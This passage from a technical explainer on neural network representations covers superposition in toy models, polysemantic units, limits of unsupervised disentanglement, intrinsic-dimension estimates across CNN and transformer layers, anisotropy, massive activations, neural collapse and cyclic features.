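x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the sum of the squared errors (x_i − x′_i)², weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. When five equally important features are each active 5% of the time and must fit in two dimensions, the best solution arranges their directions as a regular pentagon.

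To see why, take directions of length 1 and set b to zero. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, then

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

x′ = (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31)

The two neighbouring directions are 72° away, so each picks up cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of the active feature. The other two are 144° away and pick up about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. The squared error is therefore 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19.

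The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the other three. The squared error is then 0 when a stored feature is active and 1 when a dropped one is, for an average of 0.6. The pentagon's error is lower, but only because of the ReLU. In a linear network, the two values of −0.81 would also add to the pentagon's error, raising it to 1.5. This is why Elhage and colleagues found superposition in the ReLU network and not in an otherwise identical linear one.

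The network can also reduce the remaining interference by making b negative and the directions slightly longer. With a length of 1.2 and b = −0.45, a feature with the value 1 comes back as about 1 and its neighbours as 0. But a feature with the value 0.5 comes back as only 0.27, so a large negative b makes the network underestimate weaker features.

### Why rare features make superposition pay

The pentagon fails when the wrong features occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the output without an offset is

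x′ = (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0)

Feature 2 is absent, but it has the largest reconstructed value because it is a neighbour of both features that are present. If all five features have the value 1, their directions cancel, so h is zero and every reconstructed value is zero.

Entangled features interfere with each other less often when they are rarely active. If five independent features are each active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one active feature and just over 2% contain two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more, so the network must tolerate frequent interference or store fewer features.

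Elhage and colleagues trained versions of the network in which the five features differed in importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The change between arrangements can be abrupt. In the version with equally important features, when one feature was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs.

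The trained networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that appeared together and opposite directions to features that never did. When two features have opposite directions, activating one produces only negative interference on the other, which the ReLU can remove.

Once two features have interfered, it may be impossible to recover them from h. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three features, the second and third of which point in opposite directions. If the features' true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), an autoencoder that reconstructs h as well as possible can still output (0.5, 0.2, 0), which ranks the first feature highest although the second was strongest. They prove that autoencoders of this type recover the features exactly when the features are so rare that two are almost never active at once.

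A two-dimensional example also gives a misleading picture of how much interference a large network must accept. For a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the toy network is penalised for any positive interference, however small, whereas real networks presumably learn to ignore it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks.

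### Channels at a position and coordinates in a token

In a convolutional layer, features interfere with each other in the C channels only when they occur at the same position. This favours superposition, because a given feature, such as a dog's head or a curve of a particular shape, is absent from most positions in an image, even if the image contains several.

Suppose a layer with two channels used the pentagon, with feature 1 on the left of the image and feature 3 on the right. Each position has its own h, so each feature is reconstructed at full strength with only the weak interference from before. But if we average the two positions, h becomes (W₁ + W₃)/2 and the reconstruction is (0.10, 0.31, 0.10, 0, 0), so feature 2 is now strongest even though it was at neither position.

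A ResNet takes this kind of average just before its classifier. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels there and only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the number of classes alone doesn't require superposition. The grid also separates objects less well in deeper layers, so more features occur together, but those layers have more channels to represent them.

In a transformer, all the features in a token must fit into its d dimensions. Once attention has copied features from one token to another, features that started in different tokens can interfere, and deeper layers have no extra dimensions for them. Attention can also leave information in its original token until a later layer uses it, or collect it in a token that has little else to represent. Trained ViTs collect information this way, as the high-norm background tokens in DINOv2 show. Language models have a similar problem at the end of a text, because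 the last token's vector must eventually hold all the information used to predict the next word.

The architectures also differ in whether a nonlinearity acts on h itself. In the pentagon network nothing does, which resembles a transformer's residual stream: the network filters out interference only after reading h. To imitate convolutional channels and the hidden units of a transformer's MLP, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU:

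h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They trained this network with ten features of differing importance and five hidden units. When the features were active at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own unit and the next three shared the remaining two. When they were active 5–8% of the time, all five units were polysemantic. The ReLU encourages features to align with individual units, but the network can still benefit from representing several rare features in the same unit.

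### Polysemantic units in trained networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. When they generated images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle visual property common to all three.

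Based on the toy model, such a combination might cause little interference, because a cat and a car seldom occupy the same position in an image, and neither do a cat's face and its legs. A layer that combines this unit with others at the same position could then often distinguish which of the three was present. This is only a possible explanation, since Olah and colleagues identified the unit's meanings by inspection and did not measure how often the three occur together.

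Polysemantic units make it harder to follow a network's computation. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A researcher can't interpret that weight without knowing which pair of meanings is relevant.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects evidence of similar units in the MLPs of language models. Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per unit in a small language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found many polysemantic units in the Pythia models, but could often recover a concept cleanly by combining a few of them. In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 units in a version of GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units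 (1.7%).

The units outside the 1.7% aren't necessarily all polysemantic. GPT-4 may have written a poor explanation, or a unit may represent a single concept that is hard to describe. A comment on the post gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics would think it responds sometimes to heat and sometimes to the mixing of gases.

Polysemantic units don't prove superposition either. The post lists three alternatives. A layer may represent fewer features than it has units, but along directions that don't line up with the units. It may represent features nonlinearly. Or it may memorise inputs with a dense code in which no single direction has a meaning. In the post's experiments, small MLPs learned polysemantic solutions even when their layers were wide enough to solve the task perfectly with one meaning per unit. A shortage of units can't explain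 these cases, so the cause probably lies in the training process. Cui and colleagues likewise cite evidence that regularisation or noise in the units can produce polysemantic units by accident.

### Why data alone cannot identify the factors

Superposition concerns a shortage of dimensions. Research on disentanglement usually assumes a few factors and more than enough dimensions for them, but even then a network may not find the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible in general under the following premises:

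1. At least two factors generate the data.
2. The factors are independent, so that their joint probability density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d).
3. The learning method receives only the data, without labels for the factors.
4. Nothing is assumed about how the factors produce the data, or about which solutions the method prefers.

Under these premises, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. We can therefore describe the same data as generated by the factors z or by the factors f(z), and a representation that separates one set completely mixes the other.

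Take the rectangles again, and let u and v be the logarithms of width and height. If they are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, then so do

a = (u + v)/√2 and r = (u − v)/√2

Here a measures area and r measures the ratio of width to height. One program could draw u and v at random, and another could draw a and r and calculate the width and height from them. Both would produce the same collection of rectangles. Someone who saw only the rectangles could not tell which program had produced them, so no method could reliably choose the "right" pair of factors. This example works because a rotation leaves the normal distribution unchanged, but the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform distribution.

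The theorem leaves open whether a method can succeed when its assumptions suit the data. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They used six methods based on variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The random starting weights and each method's settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without using the true factors, and no evidence that these models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

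The result also depends on the measure. In the layer with the cat and car units, each unit depends only on the kind of object or only on the brightness, so the layer would get a perfect score for modularity, which measures whether each unit depends on a single factor. But its mutual information gap for the kind of object would be only 0.42 if cats, cars and neither were equally common, because two units carry information about the kind of object. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports such systematic differences between measures.

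Architecture is one of the assumptions that can make a difference under the theorem. For example, sharing weights across positions builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves. But Locatello and colleagues used the same convolutional architecture for all their models to isolate the effect of the methods.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Two networks can have the same architecture and produce the same output, yet differ greatly in how they organise the computation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends to organise it badly. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one behaviour also changes others that should be independent. For example, a network that draws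 a face might compute the left and right halves separately, and changing the hair might also change the background.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. By running a network on every pixel, they could also display each hidden unit's activations as an image.

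Kumar and colleagues took a skull-drawing network from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights and connections of the chosen networks. The researchers converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one. They then used stochastic gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image. The skulls drawn by the two networks look identical.

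The evolved network's internal representations were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and separate units represented the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry until its output layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, the mouth could open or one eye could wink, while the image still looked like a skull. Varying any single weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

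The trained network might be tidily organised along directions other than its units, so Kumar and colleagues also examined its principal components and moved the weights in random directions. The differences remained. They found the same pattern with two other images and in networks with only ReLU units.

They suspect that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the evolved skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry, whereas the trained network approached the final image directly. Evolution by itself doesn't seem to be enough, because in an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a fixed target.

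It is much less certain that the same holds for large models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from a reusable representation of symmetry, but a language model may gain a great deal from reusable arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 got such questions right, but they acknowledge that it could have had either a unified mechanism or separate ones that covered more cases. Other researchers found better evidence inside Othello-GPT, which has rules that apply only to particular squares where a person would use one general rule.

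*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in terms of causes. An observer who sees only the outputs of the two skull networks can't tell them apart, but one who also intervenes on their parts can. On this account, performance tests that check only outputs on ordinary data can't detect the problem. The restatement makes the hypothesis more precise but adds no evidence about how common such networks are.

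Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic units are likely consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy model shows that superposition can arise without such circuitry. In the pentagon, each feature has a single direction that the network uses every time, so nothing is fractured. The features interfere because five of them share two dimensions, and the pentagon is the arrangement with the lowest loss.

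### Comparing entanglement between architectures

None of these experiments compares a convolutional network with a transformer trained under matched conditions, so they can't show that either architecture's features are more entangled. InceptionV1 and GPT-2 both have polysemantic units, but the two models process different kinds of data, and researchers identified the units by different methods.

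The experiments show how much entanglement can vary within one architecture. Kumar and colleagues altered it by changing how the network reached its solution, and Locatello and colleagues' models differed because of their random starting weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in toy models with 1,000 features, the degree of superposition also depends on weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. A fair comparison of transformers and convolutional networks would therefore need several training runs of each, with the same data, objective and regularisation. It would also need to match similar parts, such as a ResNet's channels with a ViT's MLP units rather than with the coordinates of its residual stream.

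## How many dimensions the activations use

Superposition puts many features into a layer's dimensions, but a layer does not have to use all of them. For example, if all its units rose and fell together in fixed proportion, the activations would lie on a single line.

Researchers use "dimension" for three different counts. The first is the number of units. The second, the linear effective dimension, is the number of straight directions along which the activations vary appreciably. The third, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface that the activations occupy.

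### Three counts for one curve

The usual measure of linear dimension is the participation ratio. We compute the covariance matrix of the activations over many inputs. Its eigenvalues λ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. Then

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero one would give 1. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

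For intrinsic dimension, most of the studies below use TwoNN, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points are spread evenly in d dimensions around the chosen point. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, and the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches to the second. The chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is therefore μ^(−d). If F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ, then

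F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), so d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

This relationship does not depend on the density of the points. To estimate the dimension, Facco and colleagues plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, discard the largest tenth of the ratios and fit a line through the origin. The slope of that line is the estimate. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01.

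A curved line shows how the counts can disagree. Let a layer have three units with the values

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t)

where t runs once round the circle. This is a closed loop shaped like the rim of a saddle. Each unit has a variance of 1/2 and the three are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 3. But t alone fixes the position on the loop, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

TwoNN can also give a higher dimension than the participation ratio. If points fill a long, very thin tube, nearly all the variance lies along the tube, and the participation ratio is close to 1. With enough points, each point's nearest neighbours lie in every direction inside the tube, so TwoNN gives 3.

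### Estimates from layer to layer

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, eight VGGs and five ResNets). They took 500 images from each of seven classes, estimated the dimension for each class and averaged the results. The estimate rose in the early layers and then fell, a shape they call a hunchback. In the VGGs and ResNets, the peak was between 100 and 120, at 20–40% of the network's depth.

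In the last hidden layer, estimates based on about 2,000 images from all classes ranged from about 12 dimensions in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on new images, and the correlation between the estimate and the error rate was 0.94.

The surfaces on which the activations lie are evidently curved. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, about 200 principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variance in the activations, but the TwoNN estimate of their intrinsic dimension was only about 18. Ansuini and colleagues also generated artificial data with the same covariance but no other structure. The TwoNN estimate for that data was far higher and kept rising as the sample size increased.

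Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, did the same for two families of transformer, ESM-2 and Image GPT (iGPT), each in three sizes. ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in proteins, and iGPT predicts the next pixel of a small image. They averaged the token vectors of each input before measuring.

| Networks | Inputs | Vector measured | Peak estimate | Later low point |
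|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, VGG, ResNet | ImageNet photographs | Whole layer | 100–120 (VGG, ResNet) | 12–25 |
| ESM-2, 35M to 3B parameters | 25,299 proteins | Average of tokens | 20, 25, 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT, 76M to 1.4B parameters | 90,000 ImageNet photographs | Average of tokens | 25, 28, 32 | 22 |

Both families also peak early, but their dimension rises again in later layers, whereas the classifiers end at their lowest point. ESM-2 stays on a plateau for more than half its layers and then rises back towards its input value. The larger iGPT models reach a minimum at about 40% of their depth and then form a second, shallower peak. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the late changes to the task, because restoring amino acids or pixels requires the details again at the end. The object classes were clearest in the middle of the network. In the largest iGPT, 35% of an image's 30 nearest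 neighbours belonged to its own class at the minimum, the highest share of any layer.

In vision transformers, the dimension also rises and then falls with depth. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained a small ViT on 100 ImageNet classes and estimated the dimension of its class token on 1,000 images. The estimate peaked at layer 8 of 12 and was among the lowest at layer 12. This is only one small model, but *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports the same pattern in the attention heads of several vision transformers with different training objectives, using 80,000 images. Linear and TwoNN estimates were similar in the early layers but differed in later ones, so the surfaces on which the activations lie became more curved with depth.

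The results for text are less settled. In a preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in the number of dimensions used. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found one peak in the middle-to-deep layers of its language models, visible early in training.

Training produces most of this pattern. The TwoNN curve was almost flat in untrained versions of VGG-16 and iGPT. But the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance followed much the same curve in VGG-16 before and after training.

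### What the estimate depends on

The first row of the table measures whole layers and the others measure averages. Averaging removes dimensions, so we can't conclude from the table that convolutional networks use about four times as many dimensions as transformers. For example, suppose a dot can appear anywhere on a blank image. A convolutional layer's full grid varies with the dot's row and column, which makes two dimensions. The average over positions is the same wherever the dot is, apart from effects at the border, so it loses both.

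Valeriani and colleagues checked this on a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels, using CIFAR-10. Averaging lowered the estimates throughout, most of all in the early layers, where the network has few channels, but the hump remained. Comparing shapes is therefore safer than comparing heights, and we can't use the table to tell which architecture has the higher dimension.

Even with one architecture, researchers have to choose what counts as a data point. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) computes a version of the participation ratio for a ResNet-18 twice, first with the activations at 20,000 single positions as the data points, and then with the activations for 10,000 images, averaged over the positions in each image. The first calculation measures the variety of local patterns, and the second measures the variety of whole images.

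In a transformer, the measured dimension also depends on which token is used. A ViT's class token enters the first block as the same vector for every image, so its dimension there is zero, and some of the rise that Kapil and Upla measured was inevitable. In a language model like GPT, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text, so studies that compare texts often use it.

Sample size has a different effect on each measure. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive

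1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true

for P inputs and Q units sampled from a larger population. If we record every unit in the layer, only the number of inputs limits us and the 1/Q term drops out. A layer with a true ratio of 300 would then appear to have about 188 with 500 images and 283 with 5,000. The approximation assumes large numbers and activation vectors of similar length, but it shows why two studies can't compare their ratios without comparing their samples. Chun and colleagues also give a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias.

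TwoNN measures dimension at a smaller scale as the sample grows, because the neighbours are closer. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 of the points, but rose with more because the neighbours were then close enough for the noise to matter. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes where the estimate stays constant. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) did this with a vision transformer and found that the same layer had the highest estimate at each sample size, although the estimate itself changed.

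High values are unreliable because the ratio barely changes with dimension once the dimension is high. By the formula, half the points have a ratio above 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. This median is 2 for a line and 1.41 for a surface, but 1.0070 in 100 dimensions and 1.0058 in 120. Ansuini and colleagues treat all values above about 20 as lower bounds, including their peaks.

### Whether the dimension really rises

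There is a more basic objection to the hump. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. Nearly every layer f is a Lipschitz map, which means that for some constant L

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

Convolutions, ReLU, pooling and residual additions increase the distance between two inputs by at most a constant factor L, as does attention if its inputs are bounded. Such a layer f sends every point within distance r of x to within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball of radius r around x. The dimension at a point measures how fast this share shrinks as the radius goes to zero. The share can't shrink faster after the layer than before, so the layer can reduce the dimension, for example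 by flattening a surface into a line, but can't increase it.

Yet the estimates rise in all these networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimators don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms, and that treating the estimates as lower bounds doesn't make the curves reliable.

The mathematics is correct for infinitely small distances, but no sample contains those. If 1,000 points are spread over a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbours are several units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects their distances and TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer then shrinks the length by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2, although the true dimension was 2 before and after. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect.

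Ansuini and colleagues produced the early rise in estimated dimension on purpose. They brightened each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by a random amount that was the same for all its pixels. This stretched the data along one direction in pixel space, and the estimate at the input fell from about 13 to 3. A small convolutional network showed an early rise when trained on the altered digits, though it had shown none when trained on the originals. Its first layers presumably reduced the variation in brightness, which is useless for recognising digits, so that the estimate then reflected other differences between the images.

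So a rising curve is better evidence that a network has evened out the variation between directions than that it has added coordinates. Schulte and Rügamer's measurements support this reading. They recorded the activations at the last token of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The dimension estimates rose and fell with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. The same was true in convolutional networks and vision transformers. But the eigenvalues can't be the whole explanation, or Ansuini and colleagues' artificial data would have had the same low estimate as the real activations.

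The theorem also applies only to a layer's complete state. A class token's next value depends on all the other tokens, not just on its own previous value, so its dimension really can increase. The same is true of an average over tokens. The objection therefore applies fully to Ansuini and colleagues' whole-layer measurements, but is weaker for most of the transformer results.

### Vectors that share a direction

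Activations can vary in many directions and still all point roughly the same way. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, but if we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if its members share a direction like this, and usually measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between random pairs. The participation ratio doesn't detect a shared offset, because it is calculated from the covariance, which excludes the mean.

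Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found anisotropy in every layer above the input in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors for two random words had an average cosine close to 1. One explanation is that most words are rare, and training a model to predict the next word keeps pushing the vectors of rare words away from the current context, which moves them all in a similar direction.

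In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), Godey and colleagues disputed the view that rare words cause anisotropy. They found it in character-level language models, where rare words shouldn't cause it, and in transformers for speech and images. They traced it to self-attention. During training, the queries and keys drift in common directions, which allows sharper attention weights.

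This makes it likely that attention contributes, but "inherent" is too strong. ELMo, a recurrent network without self-attention, was also anisotropic, and transformers differ widely. Schulte and Rügamer measured an average cosine of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, with little change between layers. They left out the last layer, where Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the final normalisation in the large Pythia models makes the vectors nearly isotropic.

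A convolutional network with ReLUs has a simpler source of anisotropy. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the cosine between two activation vectors can't be negative either. If the values before the ReLU are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, each unit's output has a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5, and the expected cosine between two unrelated vectors in a wide layer is about 0.40²/0.5 = 0.32. This is higher than the cosine for Llama, and it arises without attention or training.

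### A few enormous coordinates

A few coordinates may also be enough to produce a high average cosine. The outlier coordinates that Dettmers found in language models are large on many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes more extreme values on only a few tokens, typically the first one and sometimes an early full stop or line break. In LLaMA-2-7B, some values exceed 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. In some models, the largest values reach 100,000 times the median.

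Massive activations barely depend on the text, and the model uses them as constants. Sun and colleagues could replace them with their averages without harming the model, but setting the same few numbers to zero ruined its predictions. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to attend somewhere, and most of that attention goes to the tokens with massive activations. When Sun and colleagues gave a model separate learned keys and values to attend to instead, the massive activations did not develop. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in vision transformers, where they are related to the high-norm patch tokens.

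They drastically change the usual measures. Suppose two tokens each have 4,096 coordinates, which are unrelated and of size about 1, except for one that is 1,000 in both. Their cosine similarity is about 1,000,000/1,004,095 = 0.996. If six coordinates were 20 in both instead, it would still be about 0.37.

If the large coordinate is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, its variance is 9,900, compared with 4,095 for all the other coordinates together. The layer's participation ratio then falls from about 4,095 to about 2. The TwoNN estimate would hardly change, because the neighbours of an ordinary token are other ordinary tokens.

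Averaging over tokens doesn't solve the problem. A value of 2,000 on the first token adds 200 to the average of a ten-token text and 20 to that of a hundred-token text, so the averages would mostly depend on text length. Leaving such tokens out, or rescaling every coordinate first, is safer.

There is less reason to expect massive activations in convolutional networks. A filter can output zero when its pattern is absent, so the network doesn't need a token to absorb unwanted attention. Batch normalisation also tends to keep the channels on similar scales, although some can still grow large in a ResNet's running sum. The closest counterpart in the experiments here is image brightness, which can also dominate the variance and hide the other dimensions. Unlike a massive activation, which the network produces in one coordinate of one token, brightness comes from the data and affects all pixels.

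### Neural collapse in the last layer

The training objective can almost completely determine the geometry of the activations at the end of a classifier. Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, 2020). In the layer before the output, the vectors for all images of a class converged towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the output layer's weight vectors lined up with them.

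For C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), the lowest value that every pair among C vectors can share. With three classes, the means lie 120° apart in a plane. In general, the means span C − 1 dimensions with equal variance in each, so after complete collapse the participation ratio is C − 1, which would be 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The intrinsic dimension is zero, because only C separate points remain.

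The networks that Ansuini and colleagues measured had not collapsed this far, since their last hidden layers still had estimated intrinsic dimensions of 12 to 25. Ansuini and colleagues argue that an output layer needs at least ten dimensions to distinguish 1,000 classes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but this holds only if each coordinate is limited to two values. Classes that have each collapsed to a single point have an intrinsic dimension of zero and are still perfectly distinguishable.

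Neural collapse can arise with little contribution from the architecture. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) removed the network and treated each image's last-layer vector as freely adjustable during training. With the usual classification loss and a penalty on large values, every best solution was collapsed. A ViT trained on class labels has the same kind of output layer and the same loss, so its class token should tend towards the same arrangement.

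A layer's width limits how many class means can be equally spaced. A thousand need 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has enough, with 2,048 channels, but ViT-B/16 has only 768 coordinates and ResNet-18 only 512 channels, so this isn't a difference between convolution and attention. GPT-2 is much further from the conditions for collapse. Its smallest version has 768 coordinates for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it can't reach zero error on its training text because the same words can have many different continuations.

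The dimension of the activations depends on the labels as well as the loss. When Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST digits, the same small network still learned its training set perfectly, but the estimated dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. Images with the same label no longer had anything systematic in common, so the network had to keep them distinct long enough to memorise each one.

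## Features that need more than one direction

A layer's activations can lie on a curved surface, and so can the part of them that represents a single feature. A network can represent brightness as a strength along one direction, but not the angle of an arrow, the day of the week or the hue of a colour, because these quantities are cyclic. Cyclic features are the main counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature has its own direction.

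### Why an angle needs two dimensions

Suppose a unit outputs an arrow's angle in degrees, from 0 to 360. Arrows at 359° and 1° look almost the same, but their outputs differ by 358. Any other formula for a single number also either jumps somewhere or gives different angles the same output. If the output changes smoothly as the arrow makes a full turn, it must return to its starting value, so it has to pass back through values it already took at other angles.

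Two coordinates are enough:

h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

This places 359° at (1.00, −0.02) and 1° at (1.00, 0.02). The distance between two angles that differ by Δ is 2 sin(Δ/2) all the way round. If we project h onto a direction v at angle φ, we get

h · v = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ)

which measures how close the arrow is to φ. No direction stands for "more angle". Adding (0, 0.5) to the point for 0° raises its angle to 27°, but adding it to the point for 180° lowers the angle to 153°. To raise every angle by the same amount, we have to rotate the plane, which is still a linear operation.

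A quantity with two ends, such as length, fits on a straight line, but a network may still represent it along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it counts characters.

### One feature or several

Brightness and size also take up two dimensions, but they are two features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for telling such cases apart. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

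- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The inputs fall into two separate groups, and b is zero throughout one of them.

Latitude and longitude are independent parts of a location. Dog breed splits into separate groups if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A circle with evenly spread points is irreducible because it can't be split in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, since sin θ must be 0 when cos θ is 1, and rotating the circle only produces the same circle. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no coordinate is zero for a whole group of inputs.

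Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b that any rotation achieves. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band:

M = max over v, c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

With ε = 0.1, the mixture index M is about 22% for points spread evenly around a circle. For two features that are equally common and never active together, M is at least 50%, because a band along either axis contains all the points on that axis. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Both scores describe only how the activations are distributed, so they can't show whether the network uses the feature as a unit.

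### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A convolutional layer's grid records where a curve is in the image, because the layer is equivariant to translation. The channels at that position have to represent which way the curve faces. *Curve Detectors* describes ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that do this and together cover all orientations. Each responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, regardless of brightness, texture or colour.

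A small example shows how rotated copies of one filter produce a loop. Take four channels that prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with the response ReLU(cos(θ − φ)):

0° → (1, 0, 0, 0)

45° → (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)

90° → (0, 1, 0, 0)

Turning the curve by 90° moves every value one place along the list, and a full turn returns the values to where they began. The loop doesn't lie in a plane because the ReLU bends it. Without the ReLU, each channel would be a mixture of cos θ and sin θ, and the loop would be a flat circle however many channels there were.

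The ten units leave gaps between their preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found features that match the known units and others that fill several of the gaps. If more units and features keep turning up between the old ones, they may all be samples of one continuous loop.

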